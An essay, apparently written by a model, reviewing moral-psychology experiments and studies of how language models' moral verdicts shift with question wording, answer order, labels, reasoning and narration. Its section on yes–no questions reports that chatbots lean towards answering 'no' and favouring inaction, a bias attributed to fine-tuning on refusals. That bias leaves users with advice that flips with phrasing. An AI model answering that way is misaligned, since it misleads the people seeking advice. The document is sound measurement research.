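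Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) went beyond comparing cases and guided people through a particular line of reasoning before they judged. Their paper, *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, adapts Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose the principles of a just society without knowing what position they will occupy in it. In the version for Push, participants imagine that they are equally likely to be any of the six people whose lives are at stake, so they would have a five in six chance of surviving if someone pushes the stranger and a one in six chance if nobody does. They say what they would want, then answer the ordinary question about whether the push is acceptable.

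Across seven experiments with 6,261 participants, people who had done this exercise gave more cost–benefit answers than those who had not. The effect appeared in Push, a medical dilemma, a real choice between charities and a question about how self-driving cars should behave. Control conditions showed that neither practice with probabilities nor simply taking someone else's perspective explained the effect, so the content of the reasoning mattered.

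Whether the exercise makes judgments more accurate depends on whether its question is the right one. It counteracts selfishness well, for example when someone decides how her own car should treat pedestrians. But a person judging Push from the outside has no obvious selfish interest to set aside. The exercise also gives everyone an equal chance of being each person, which turns a moral question into one about the best odds, and saving the larger number always gives the best odds. A defender of the rule against killing can accept that everyone would want those odds and still deny that this permits anybody to push an unwilling man. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would reject utilitarianism, partly because he did not let them assume that every position was equally likely.

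The kind of reasoning generally seems to matter more than the amount of time. Mental load, deadlines and instructions to concentrate have had small or inconsistent effects, while a relevant comparison, a good argument or the veil of ignorance can change many people's verdicts. The contrast is not quite fair, because these exercises supply a consideration and so hint at an answer, while people who are only told to think must find their own considerations. Some participants may have changed their verdicts just because of the hint.

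### Which answer to trust

In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), Greene argues that people should rely more on slow reasoning when a moral problem is unfamiliar. His argument does not depend on the average results of these experiments. He compares the mind to a camera with quick automatic settings that work well in ordinary conditions and a manual mode that is slower but more flexible. Genes, culture and personal experience have shaped people's automatic moral reactions. If none of these could have prepared people for a problem, it would take what Greene calls a cognitive miracle for their automatic reactions to be reliable.

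The argument is plausible, but Greene's use of it to favour cost–benefit answers is harder to defend. People can also reason slowly from rights or promises, and the two-response experiments suggest that cost–benefit answers are usually quick as well. If a problem is unfamiliar, that is a reason to examine every immediate judgment about it, including the judgment that five deaths are worse than one killing.

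De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, criticises the wider assumption that deliberate thinking is correct by definition. Suter and Hertwig, for instance, made this mistake when they considered whether making people deliberate for 3 minutes had impaired their judgment. They argued that it did not look impaired because the deliberators gave more cost–benefit answers, which Greene associates with a more cognitive way of thinking. This shows that the verdicts were better only if cost–benefit answers are better to begin with.

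Selim Berker had already made a more general objection to earlier versions of Greene's argument in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009). He reconstructed the best version roughly as follows.

1. Rule-based intuitions respond to features that make a case personal, such as whether the agent uses physical force on the victim.
2. Those features are morally irrelevant.
3. Therefore, rule-based intuitions respond to morally irrelevant features, and people should not trust them.

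According to Berker, the argument depends mostly on its second premise, which brain scans cannot support because it is a moral claim and needs a moral defense. If physical force is irrelevant, people have a reason to discount an intuition that depends on it, whether the intuition comes from an emotional process or a calculating one. The argument also ignores the possibility that cost–benefit reasoning fails to respond to something relevant, such as the stranger's right not to be used as a tool.

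Greene can accept that science needs a moral premise and still maintain that it contributes something. People often don't know which features their verdicts depend on, and experiments can reveal this. Experiments on order and framing are a good example. If they show that the order of the cases affects a judgment, we can criticise that judgment using only the uncontroversial premise that order is morally irrelevant. Whether physical force is morally relevant is much more controversial. Berker's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that the science by itself favours cost–benefit answers, but experiments can still help show what influences a verdict.

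Peter Railton disputes Greene's picture of immediate judgments. In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), he argues that the emotional system behind many intuitions learns from experience, adjusting when what happens differs from what it led people to expect. People can learn a great deal this way that they can't put into words. An experienced nurse may feel uneasy about sending a patient home before she can say what is wrong, and it would be foolish to ignore her just because she answered quickly. On Railton's view, a reluctance to push strangers off bridges may similarly reflect what people have learned about violence and about those willing to use it.

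In the trolley story, the push is certain to work and nothing else will. Nobody could be sure of that in real life, so an intuition against pushing could be an excellent guide to real emergencies and still be wrong about the story. It could also be right about the story, if pushing is wrong for reasons other than the risk of failure. Railton's argument supports trusting the intuition in the conditions where people acquired it, while Greene's supports doubting it outside them. Railton and Greene mostly disagree about how far what people have learned applies to new cases.

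Whether experience makes moral intuitions reliable seems to depend mainly on feedback. A nurse finds out she misjudged a patient when the patient she sent home comes back in a worse condition. A slave owner whose neighbours all kept slaves could have a lifetime of experience without anyone he listened to correcting his moral intuitions. Slow reasoning has the same problem, since people may have picked up its premises in the same way, but it does allow them to notice when two premises conflict. Someone who at first rejects pushing the man in the footbridge case and accepts it after reflection may have corrected a squeamish reaction or talked herself out of a sound one. Only an argument about the push itself could show which, not the order of her answers.

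## Yes–no and two-option questions put to language models

Most tests of models' moral views ask for a one-word answer, which is yes, no, or the label of one of two options. Such answers are easy to count, but they can depend on the question's form as well as its content. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) measured this dependence in models and people.

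Their first study gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 people in the United States and to models that either advised someone or stood in for a participant. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Thirteen dilemmas, including one about medically assisted suicide, set a cost–benefit answer against a moral rule. The other nine, such as whether to save water in a drought, set self-interest against the common good.

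### Doing nothing and answering "no"

In the 13 moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a rule. Psychologists call this preference "omission bias", and people have it too. Many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so the preference isn't necessarily a mistake.

In the other nine problems the models were more altruistic than people, but here too only when the altruistic option required no action. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant leaving things as they were, such as staying in a hated job that helps others.

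The tendency to answer "no" is harder to defend. People usually ask whether they should do something, so "no" also means inaction, and an experimenter has to reverse the question to tell the two apart. 404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model with this tendency answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call, so its advice depends on how the user words the question.

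Cheung and her colleagues found the lean again in a second study, with 474 people for comparison, and in a third, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. In the Reddit dilemmas, the direction of the question changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the four models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points. The effect in people was less than half as large as in the least affected model. For the most affected model, at least about 17 percent of the answers must have been wrong, whatever the right answers are. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, named GPT-4o as an exception to the lean.

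### Where in training the biases arise

Developers first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it, or train it further, to behave as a chatbot should. In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one with only the initial training, the fine-tuned chatbot, and Centaur, which had been fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot showed both biases strongly and the other two did not.

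Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases likely come from fine-tuning for chatbot use. The result for Centaur supports this conclusion because it suggests that fine-tuning alone does not cause the biases. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and a version that answered almost at random would also show no bias. The strength of the evidence from the version without fine-tuning therefore depends on how well that version can tell the dilemmas apart.

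Maximilian Maier, one of the three researchers, told Dolan that companies had introduced these biases while trying to make the models behave well. This is plausible because companies commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their responses, and a rater who sees one sensible refusal cannot know that the model would also have refused the opposite request.

### Three things in one answer

A lean towards "no" could be a preference for rejecting things, for the word "no", or for whichever option comes last, since "yes or no" puts "no" at the end. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' choices were also highly sensitive to format changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views did not hold.

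*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) introduces a way to separate these causes. Each dilemma has a cost–benefit course of action and a rule-based one. The model has to say whether it approves of a course or, in a separate conversation, whether it opposes it, and either "yes" or "no" may be listed first. The table shows which answer favours the cost–benefit course in each version.

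| Question about the cost–benefit course | Options as printed | Answer that favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | yes, no | yes (first) |
| Do you oppose? | yes, no | no (second) |
| Do you approve? | no, yes | yes (second) |
| Do you oppose? | no, yes | no (first) |

A model that always picks the first option will favour the cost–benefit course in the first and fourth rows, and one that always answers "no" will favour it in the second and fourth. The usual check uses only the first two rows, where "yes" is always first and "no" always second, so it can't distinguish a habit of picking the first option from a habit of answering "yes", or a habit of picking the second from one of answering "no". The first two rows give only the sum of the word's effect and the position's effect, but with all four rows each can be calculated separately.

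With its reasoning mode off and "yes" printed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the cost–benefit course 91 percentage points less often when "yes" meant favouring it than when "no" did. Huang attributes 70 points of this gap to the model's lean towards the word "no" and 21 to its lean towards the second option. When "no" is printed first, the two leanings work against each other, leaving a gap of 49 points in the same direction.

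The four versions still can't distinguish a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for agreeing with the question, because answering "yes" is agreeing. Huang therefore repeated the experiment with the labels A and B. A stands for the affirmative answer in half the versions and B in the other half. The question and the printed order vary as before, which makes eight versions. If a model still endorses the cost–benefit course more often when asked whether it approves than when asked whether it opposes, neither the labels nor their order can explain the difference. Huang calls this remaining preference verdict attachment.

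One objection to the method is that someone with no opinion could honestly answer "no" to both questions, because approving and opposing are not exact opposites. But such a respondent would also reject both with neutral labels, whereas Sonnet 4.5's preference between affirming and rejecting was then close to zero (+0.04), so its lean was towards a word and a position on the page. The objection does not apply to a model that affirms both questions, since nobody can consistently approve of a course of action and oppose it.

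### Stance and pull

For any such pair of versions, let *p*₊ be the probability that the model endorses the cost–benefit course when the format favours that course, for instance by printing it first. Let *p*₋ be the probability that the model endorses the cost–benefit course when the format favours the other one.

- The stance is *z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1. It runs from −1 (always the rule-based course) to +1 (always the cost–benefit course).
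- The pull of the format is *b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋. It is zero if the format makes no difference.

Suppose a model endorses the cost–benefit course 90 percent of the time when it comes first and 30 percent of the time when it comes second. Then *z* = 0.9 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.2 and *b* = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The model leans slightly towards the cost–benefit course, but the effect of order is three times as large. A tester who used only one order would therefore report strong support for that course if it came first and clear opposition if it came second.

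The pull is also easier to interpret than a flip rate. If the answers in this example are independent draws, an answer to the first version will differ from an answer to the second 66 percent of the time. But two answers to the same version will also differ 18 percent of the time for the first version and 42 percent for the second. This random variation inflates the flip rate, but it averages out of *b* over enough repetitions.

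### Why easy dilemmas hide the problem

A model may show no pull because the format doesn't influence it, or because it favors one course so strongly that no format could change its answer. To tell these apart, Huang also measured stance without yes-or-no answers, by having the models rate how acceptable each course was. The ratings used 24 forms, which varied in scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100) and in whether the high end meant good or bad. The stance *θ* is the average rating of the cost–benefit course minus that of the alternative, and again runs from −1 to +1.

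The form of a rating question can also bias the answer, but Huang found a typical spread of 0.10 to 0.21 between forms that should agree, compared with biases of up to 0.9 in the yes-or-no answers.

The probability of endorsing the cost–benefit course is then modelled as *p*± = *σ*((*θ* ± *m*)/*s*), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Here *m* is how far the format shifts the model's effective stance, and *s* is how gradually its answers switch between the two courses as its stance changes. With *m* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.1, the results are as follows.

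| Stance *θ* | *p*₊ | *p*₋ | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 0.998 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | over 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The same susceptibility has a large effect when a model is about equally likely to give either answer to a dilemma, and almost none when it strongly favors one. A test made up of easy questions would therefore make any model look stable. In the kidney experiments, which repeated both easy and controversial choices, people's answers were also more stable on the easy ones.

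In Huang's fitted values, near-zero pulls had different causes. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was balanced on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis and still barely responded to the word or the position, which is good evidence that these did not influence it. Gemini 3 Flash was near balance on only three dilemmas, and on those the word and the position pulled strongly in opposite directions. Claude Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting switched so sharply between courses of action (*s* = 0.03) that its susceptibility could not be estimated well.

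### The pulls in ten models

Huang ran the full set of questions on 20 established dilemmas about killing, omission, redistribution and assisted dying. The study ran 1.35 million trials on ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, which different reasoning settings expanded to 23 configurations. Two dilemmas about vets triggered refusals in some models, so the main analysis uses the other 18.

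The number of trials makes the estimates for these dilemmas precise, but it doesn't show that other dilemmas would give the same results, because all the trials used the same 18 stories.

Every configuration had at least one pull that differed significantly from zero. This is less impressive than it sounds, because Huang tested several pulls in each configuration without correcting for the number of tests, and a few would look significant by chance. The large pulls are another matter. If each dilemma has a correct verdict, Sonnet 4.5's difference of 91 points means that at least 45 percent of its answers to the two "yes"-first versions were wrong, whichever verdicts are correct. (Some of its answers are missing from the calculation, as are some from Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the next largest difference at 74 points.)

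GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had the opposite problem. It looked almost perfect on the yes-or-no questions, with a total difference of −0.08 and a word pull of −0.03, but with neutral labels it endorsed the cost–benefit course 42 percentage points more often when asked whether it approved than when asked whether it opposed. The pull also appeared with every set of labels other than A and B that Huang used for this test, at sizes between 0.16 and 0.42.

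Luna's large preference for affirming disappeared when the answers were "yes" and "no", probably because Luna also tended to avoid the word "yes" and the two tendencies cancelled out. This explanation assumes that the preference for affirming is as strong with "yes" and "no" as with A and B, which the experiment can't check directly. Either way, someone who tested both models only with reversed yes-or-no questions would rank Luna among the best and miss its largest bias.

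Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern as Luna, but more weakly. Some of the newest models lean towards agreeing with the question, so the older lean towards "no" is not simply fading with new releases. Neither a model's release date nor its size predicted its biases, so a tester can't correct for them by subtracting a standard amount.

### What reasoning changed

Huang tested some models at more than one reasoning setting, so the results show what happened to each pull as reasoning increased. The table gives some of the results at the lowest and highest settings.

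| Model and pull | Lowest setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, towards a position | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, towards affirming | +0.42 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, total yes–no difference | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, total yes–no difference | +0.01 | +0.11 |

Reasoning helped most where the biases were largest. The total yes–no difference moved towards zero by 0.70 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 in Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 in Opus 5. Reasoning did not remove every bias in the models it helped. In Sonnet 4.6, the pull towards a position nearly vanished, but the pull towards a word showed no clear change. Luna's preference for affirming fell by half, but its total difference stayed the same, so the usual check would have missed the improvement. In GPT-5.4-mini, the total difference rose to +0.19 at the middle setting before falling to +0.11.

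These results are better news for reflection than most of the human experiments, in which waiting or thinking harder did little to reduce the effects of order and wording. Still, they concern stability, not accuracy. Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had only small pulls of any kind, and its ratings of the dilemmas were nearly the same as without reasoning, so in its case reasoning seems to have made the existing stance easier to read. (Later experiments compare models with reasoning off and on in other kinds of question.)

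Models often didn't reason when Huang asked them to. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens on 96.5 percent of calls, Sonnet 5 on 99.1 percent and Luna on 60.5 percent. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 used a median of seven. Only its highest setting produced a substantial amount, with a median of 656. An experimenter who found no difference between Sonnet 5's answers at "none" and "low" would have learned almost nothing about reasoning, since nearly all the answers at both settings were immediate judgments. Testers can detect this problem by counting a model's reasoning tokens, a check they don't have for people who are made to wait.

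### Letting the model answer in its own words

One way to avoid the problems caused by labels and answer options is to let the model answer in free text. Huang did this after describing each dilemma and its two courses of action. A second model then classified each answer as favouring the cost–benefit course, the rule-based course or neither.

This method relies on the classifier to read each answer correctly, so Huang compared classifiers from two model families. They agreed on 99.3 percent of the answers. In every disagreement, one found a commitment to a course of action and the other did not. Both found a commitment in 97.5 percent of 23,035 responses, so the models rarely avoided the question.

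Across dilemmas, the stance in free text correlated with the stance in ratings at a median of 0.87, and equally well with *z*, the stance from yes-or-no answers after the pulls cancelled. Three different methods therefore give roughly the same stance in each model, which is good evidence that these models have a stance to measure. The correlation is weaker evidence about close dilemmas, because the 18 stories ranged from those a model firmly accepted to those it firmly rejected, and agreement on the clear ones can produce a high correlation even if the methods often disagree near the middle.

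### Whether the choices form a ranking

A model can contradict itself across different cases as well as on the same case. Suppose it judges that setting traps for stray cats is worse than spraying graffiti on a courthouse, that the graffiti is worse than an ambassador joking abroad about the stupidity of his own country, and that the joke is worse than the traps. If acts can be ranked by how wrong they are, at least one of these judgments is mistaken. Judgments that avoid such circles are called transitive.

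Between January and April 2026, Wasson, Song and colleagues tested Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast for transitivity (*Do large language models rank moral values?*, 2026). They asked the models which of two wrongs was worse, 1 or 2, and described each wrong in one sentence. The wrongs broke seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity.

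The researchers paired seven principles in all 21 possible ways and wrote each pair as a choice at six levels of severity, in two orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model, or 60 sets across the five models.

The researchers measured the probability that the model's first token would be "1" or "2" instead of sampling answers. This probability is the same every time, so random variation between runs can't explain any change. The method excluded Claude, for which these probabilities are not available, and required the models to run without reasoning. All the results are therefore about immediate judgments, and reasoning might have made the choices more orderly or less.

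A set passed the weaker test if some ranking of the seven principles agreed with the model's more probable choice in every pair, and 36 of the 60 sets did. The stricter test required the model to follow the ranking with a probability of at least 90 percent in every pair. Only eight sets passed it, six of them from GPT-5.2. A third test allowed the model to use different rankings on different occasions, and 13 sets passed it.

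Only 0.24 percent of the possible patterns of choices among seven things are transitive, so hardly any set would pass the weaker test by chance. The models were clearly choosing systematically in those 36 sets. It is doubtful that their choices had anything to do with morality, because when the researchers swapped the two situations in every pair, the ranking or the violations changed in 26 of the 30 comparisons. Of the other four, two had the same violation in both orders, and two, both from GPT-5.2, had the same full ranking in both.

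The figure of 26 counts small and large changes alike. At the highest severity, GPT-5.2 only swapped authority and sanctity, which were adjacent in the ranking. At the fifth level, Llama 4's second ranking was almost the exact reverse of its first. It reversed 20 of its 21 choices, which means that in 20 pairs it picked the same position both times, regardless of which option was there. Gemini did the same at that level, and Grok reversed 18 of its 21 choices at the fourth.

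All six of these sets passed the weaker test, transitivity, but a model can pass it through position bias alone. If the two situations in each question always appear in the order of a fixed list, a model that always picks the first produces a perfectly transitive ranking that matches the list. If the situations are swapped, the same model produces the reverse ranking. These sets illustrate why Wasson and colleagues call transitivity necessary but not sufficient for weighing moral values.

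### What averaging does

Researchers often average a model's answers over many questions before drawing conclusions. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed the weaker test, while Llama 4 still had no ranking. The four had nearly the same ranking, with breaches of physical care as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad, as most people had also judged in an earlier experiment.

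For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not appear in any of the separate sets. The paper reports the same for GPT-5.2, but its detailed results contradict this because GPT-5.2 gave the averaged ranking in both orders at the fourth level of severity.

Averaging sets of choices can produce a ranking even when none of those sets gives a ranking on its own. An example has three wrongs, X, Y and Z, and two sets of choices between them.

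| | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X worse than Y | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Y worse than Z | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| X worse than Z | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

In the first set, the model's judgments form a circle: X is worse than Y, Y is worse than Z, and Z is worse than X. The second set forms a circle in the opposite direction. Yet the average of the two consistently ranks X above Y and Y above Z. Averaging can also turn two sets that each give a consistent ranking into one that doesn't.

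The averaged ranking may reflect the severity of the examples rather than the principles. The researchers used human ratings to sort the wrongs by severity, and at every level people rated the breach of physical care as more serious than the breach of loyalty. The models could have ranked killing cats above joking about one's country because killing cats is worse, and they might have reversed the ranking if the example of disloyalty had been treason.

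Wasson and colleagues call the averaged ranking an artifact. That seems right for averaging over levels of severity, which combines different acts and can hide real differences between them. Averaging over the two orders is easier to justify, because only the position of the acts changes. Like Huang's *z*, it cancels the effect of position and leaves the stance. But *z* is informative only alongside *b*. In Llama 4's fifth set, position decided 20 of the 21 choices, so any ranking left after averaging the two orders would describe preferences too weak to determine the model's answer in either order.

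## Everyday conflicts retold to language models

People who ask a chatbot for moral advice usually describe a personal conflict in their own words, rather than a standard dilemma with two labelled options. Another person might describe the same conflict differently. In a March 2026 paper, van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested how much the way a conflict is described affects the verdict. They used 2,939 posts about personal conflicts from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, dating from January to March 2025.

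GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all of which now have successors, judged each post. They could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or answer that the post left out something important. Each model gave its verdict before a one-paragraph explanation, so these were immediate judgments.

### Eleven versions of each post

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which took no part in the judging, rewrote every post in 11 ways. Three versions contained a trivial edit, such as a change in the weather. Six contained a remark meant to shift blame towards or away from the narrator, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted." One version retold the story in the third person and called the narrator "the main person". The last stayed in the first person but dropped the forum's slang and ended by asking "Am I at fault?"

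Two reviewers audited 100 of the rewritten posts. Both found that all 100 kept the central conflict, and 94 passed both reviewers' overall check. However, one reviewer noticed unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8. They agreed on only 75 of the 100 posts, so they flagged just one post in common. Most of the problems were minor, such as a shift in tone, but small changes were evidently hard to spot, and tone may matter in an experiment about storytelling.

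The table gives the percentage of verdicts that differed from a model's usual verdict on the original post.

| Model | Trivial edits | Added remarks | Changed narration | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3 | 12.1 | 17.2 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1 | 10.7 | 22.8 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2 | 10.6 | 27.0 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6 | 10.0 | 30.2 | 9.8 |
| All four | 7.5 | 10.8 | 24.3 | 8.3 |

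Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the trivial edits had little effect beyond noise. This probably understates their effect a little, because three runs are more likely to disagree with each other than a single run is to depart from the usual verdict. Suppose a model gives one of two verdicts on a post, the rarer one with probability *p*. Three runs will disagree with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*), and a fourth run will differ from their most common verdict with probability *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + 4*p*(1 − *p*)). The second probability is always between a third and two thirds of the first.

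A fair estimate of the noise floor is therefore about 3 to 6 percent for the four models and below 3 percent for GPT-4.1, so the trivial edits probably did change some verdicts. However, some of the edits may not have been trivial. In a post about body image, Gemini deleted the sentence giving the narrator's age, height and weight, and at least three of the four models changed their verdicts.

### The caffeinated tea

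One post came from someone whose girlfriend gets severe anxiety from caffeine. When she asked for a cup of Earl Grey, the narrator asked whether she was sure, and she felt judged. Three models blamed nobody and one blamed the girlfriend. Gemini then replaced the narrator's closing question, about whether it was wrong to question her decision, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." After this edit, the three models that had blamed nobody blamed the narrator, whom Claude 3.7 Sonnet called "paternalistic".

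The example is more dramatic than most. Self-justifying remarks changed 11 percent of verdicts overall and raised the share that blamed the narrator by only 1.9 percentage points. But the three kinds of remark meant to help the narrator moved more verdicts towards blaming the narrator (1,404) than away (938). If the models had simply been flattering the user, more verdicts should have moved away from blame.

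Not all of these changes are errors. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" adds a fact about the narrator's past, and friends who say that someone overreacted may be right. In the tea story, the edit also removed an expression of doubt, and a person who wonders whether they overstepped may seem more considerate than one who is sure they did nothing wrong. Still, the narrator asked whether it was wrong to question the girlfriend's choice, and the narrator's later opinion seems a poor reason to change the answer.

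Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that rewriting a post changes a model's verdict mainly when its verdicts on the original already vary. They collected 15 verdicts per model on each of 200 original posts, used 14 to measure the spread, and counted how often the verdicts on rewritten versions differed from the 15th. Verdicts changed more often on posts with a wider spread. The fitted chance of a change was 35 to 55 percent where the spread was equivalent to a 65–35 split between two verdicts, and 15 to 25 percent where the original verdicts were almost unanimous.

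However, a model with a 65–35 split will give different verdicts about 45 percent of the time when it judges the identical post twice, so rewriting may have added little noise in those cases. The effect of rewriting is easier to see where the model's verdicts had seemed consistent, because repeating the question there would have changed only a few percent of them.

### How much of the effect is point of view

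Changes to the narration altered more verdicts than any other kind of rewriting. The third-person version changed 27.3 percent of verdicts, and the first-person version changed 21.3 percent. Because the original posts were already in the first person, point of view can't explain most of the effect.

The answer format also changed, from the forum's own labels for who is "the asshole" in the original posts to labels such as "at fault" and "not at fault" in the retold versions. Someone who forgets a friend's birthday is at fault but not necessarily an asshole, so a model could give different verdicts on the two versions and be correct both times. Comparing the two retold versions would have isolated the effect of point of view better, although their instructions also differed slightly.

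Most of the changes in blame cancelled out. The two retold versions together moved 1,852 verdicts towards blaming the narrator and 1,254 away, a net shift of less than 3 percentage points. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, found a similarly small net shift in newer models. They gave a model 1 point if it blamed the narrator more in the third-person version of a post, 0 if it blamed them less, and 0.5 if the verdict was the same. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged between 0.47 and 0.50, while the older Llama 4 Scout averaged 0.56.

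These scores are good evidence that the three newer models don't generally favour whoever is telling the story, but they aren't evidence that the models' verdicts are stable. A model that changed every verdict, half of them in each direction, would also score 0.50.

### Whether the telling is evidence

A switch to the third person may justify a different verdict even if the stated facts stay the same. People who describe their own quarrels have a motive to leave out what they did badly, whereas a neutral third-person account suggests an outsider with nothing to gain. A first-person account can also show whether the narrator feels regret or has tried to understand the other side. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that changing the point of view can subtly alter how intentional an act seems or how close the people seem, and that these changes can matter morally.

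Point of view is therefore not clearly irrelevant. It is less relevant if the tester tells the model to take the stated facts as true, because the narrator's honesty then no longer matters. But this defence of the models applies mainly to the third-person version. The narrator still tells the story in the other version, so evidence about the narrator could explain the 21.3 percent only if the rewriting also changed the tone or removed signs of regret.

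The defence also suggests that models should side with the narrator less often in the first person, because a careful judge would trust a self-interested account less. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) reports the opposite tendency in 72 responses to ambiguous social situations. Models adopted the narrator's reading in 13 of 36 first-person versions and in 7 of 36 third-person ones. This gap could be due to chance, since the sample is so small. If the gap is real, it looks more like taking the speaker's side than weighing testimony.

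### Changing only the instructions

In another part of the study, van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept 100 original posts unchanged and varied the instructions. When the models had to explain before giving a verdict, 22.8 percent of verdicts changed. When the same instructions appeared in the system prompt (text that a developer supplies ahead of the user's message), 22.5 percent changed. When the models received only the story, with no request for a verdict, 55 percent changed.

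Asking a model to explain before it gives a verdict turns an immediate judgment into a reasoned one, while moving the instructions adds no reasoning. Both changed nearly the same share of verdicts overall, so the first result is weak evidence that reasoning itself had an effect. GPT-4.1 changed 21 percent of its verdicts when it explained first and 39 percent when the instructions moved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 13 and 11 percent, respectively. Verdicts that blamed everybody or nobody became somewhat more common after an explanation (20.5 versus 15.2 percent), but without agreed answers it is impossible to tell whether that was an improvement.

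The paper calls instructions the largest source of instability, but these percentages aren't comparable with the 24.3 percent for narration, because the researchers selected equal numbers of posts for each of the four verdicts about fault in the experiment on instructions. In the full collection, 55.6 percent of verdicts blamed only the other party, and those are the most stable. About 40 percent of them changed across the four sets of instructions, compared with about 80 percent of the rest. If the experiment had matched the full collection's mix of verdicts, the overall figure would fall from about 71 to about 58 percent, and instructions would still matter a great deal.

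The 55 percent for free advice is the least certain figure, because GPT-4.1-mini sorted the free-text replies into the five verdicts. Two people who sorted a sample of replies agreed with each other about two thirds of the time, but the classifier agreed with one of them on only 48 percent of replies and with the other on 56 percent. It found no verdict in 40 percent of the replies, compared with 15 to 19 percent for the two people. The sample deliberately included many ambiguous replies, so these rates are probably worse than usual, but a good part of the 55 percent could still be misclassification. Huang's classifiers agreed far more often, but they only had to tell two courses of action apart, which is easier.

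It is easier to judge whether a reply blames the narrator at all, and the two people agreed on this 89 percent of the time. By this measure, models were clearly gentler when giving open-ended advice than when asked for a verdict, with 775 judgments shifting towards clearing the narrator and 100 towards blaming them. Someone who describes a quarrel without asking for a verdict may therefore get none of the criticism that the same model would have given if asked who was at fault.

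### Reasoning models and re-checking

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four models that reason before they answer: o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. On 1,200 original and rewritten posts, these models changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts, a little below the 22 to 28 percent that the ordinary models changed when their instructions changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only model tested with and without extended thinking on the same weights. It gave the same verdict under all three structured sets of instructions on 69.2 percent of posts with extended thinking and 67.8 percent without it.

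Three of the four models show their reasoning, and the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to search 9,831 of the reasoning traces for re-checking, such as reconsidering a first impression or building the best case for the other side. A model's verdicts agreed 37.9 percent of the time when it re-checked under all three sets of instructions, compared with 76.2 percent when it re-checked under none of them.

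Hard cases could make re-checking look harmful even if it isn't, because models may both re-check them more often and give less stable verdicts on them. In a hypothetical set of posts, half are easy and half are hard. Models re-check 20 percent of the easy posts and 80 percent of the hard ones. Their verdicts are stable on 90 percent of the easy posts and 40 percent of the hard ones, whether or not they re-check. Verdicts are then stable on 50 percent of the re-checked posts and 80 percent of the others, although re-checking made no difference. The gap could appear even if re-checking helped a little.

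Van Nuenen and Sachdeva favour this explanation, partly because the models tended to re-check the same posts. When one model re-checked, the others did so 85.2 percent of the time. The paper's main text gives the overall re-checking rate as 45.8 percent, which would make this overlap strong evidence, but an appendix gives it as 85.6 percent, which would make the overlap no more than chance would produce. The models also disagreed with one another much more on posts with a lot of re-checking, which is better support for the explanation.

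A fairer test compares several attempts at the same question, which keeps difficulty fixed. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) did this for ten reasoning models in maths and science, and found that attempts with more reviewing were less accurate. Deleting abandoned lines of thought from unsuccessful attempts also raised accuracy, which suggests that a model's false starts can mislead it later. So difficulty may not be the whole explanation. However, a moral consideration that a model raises and then sets aside is less clearly a mistake than an abandoned calculation.

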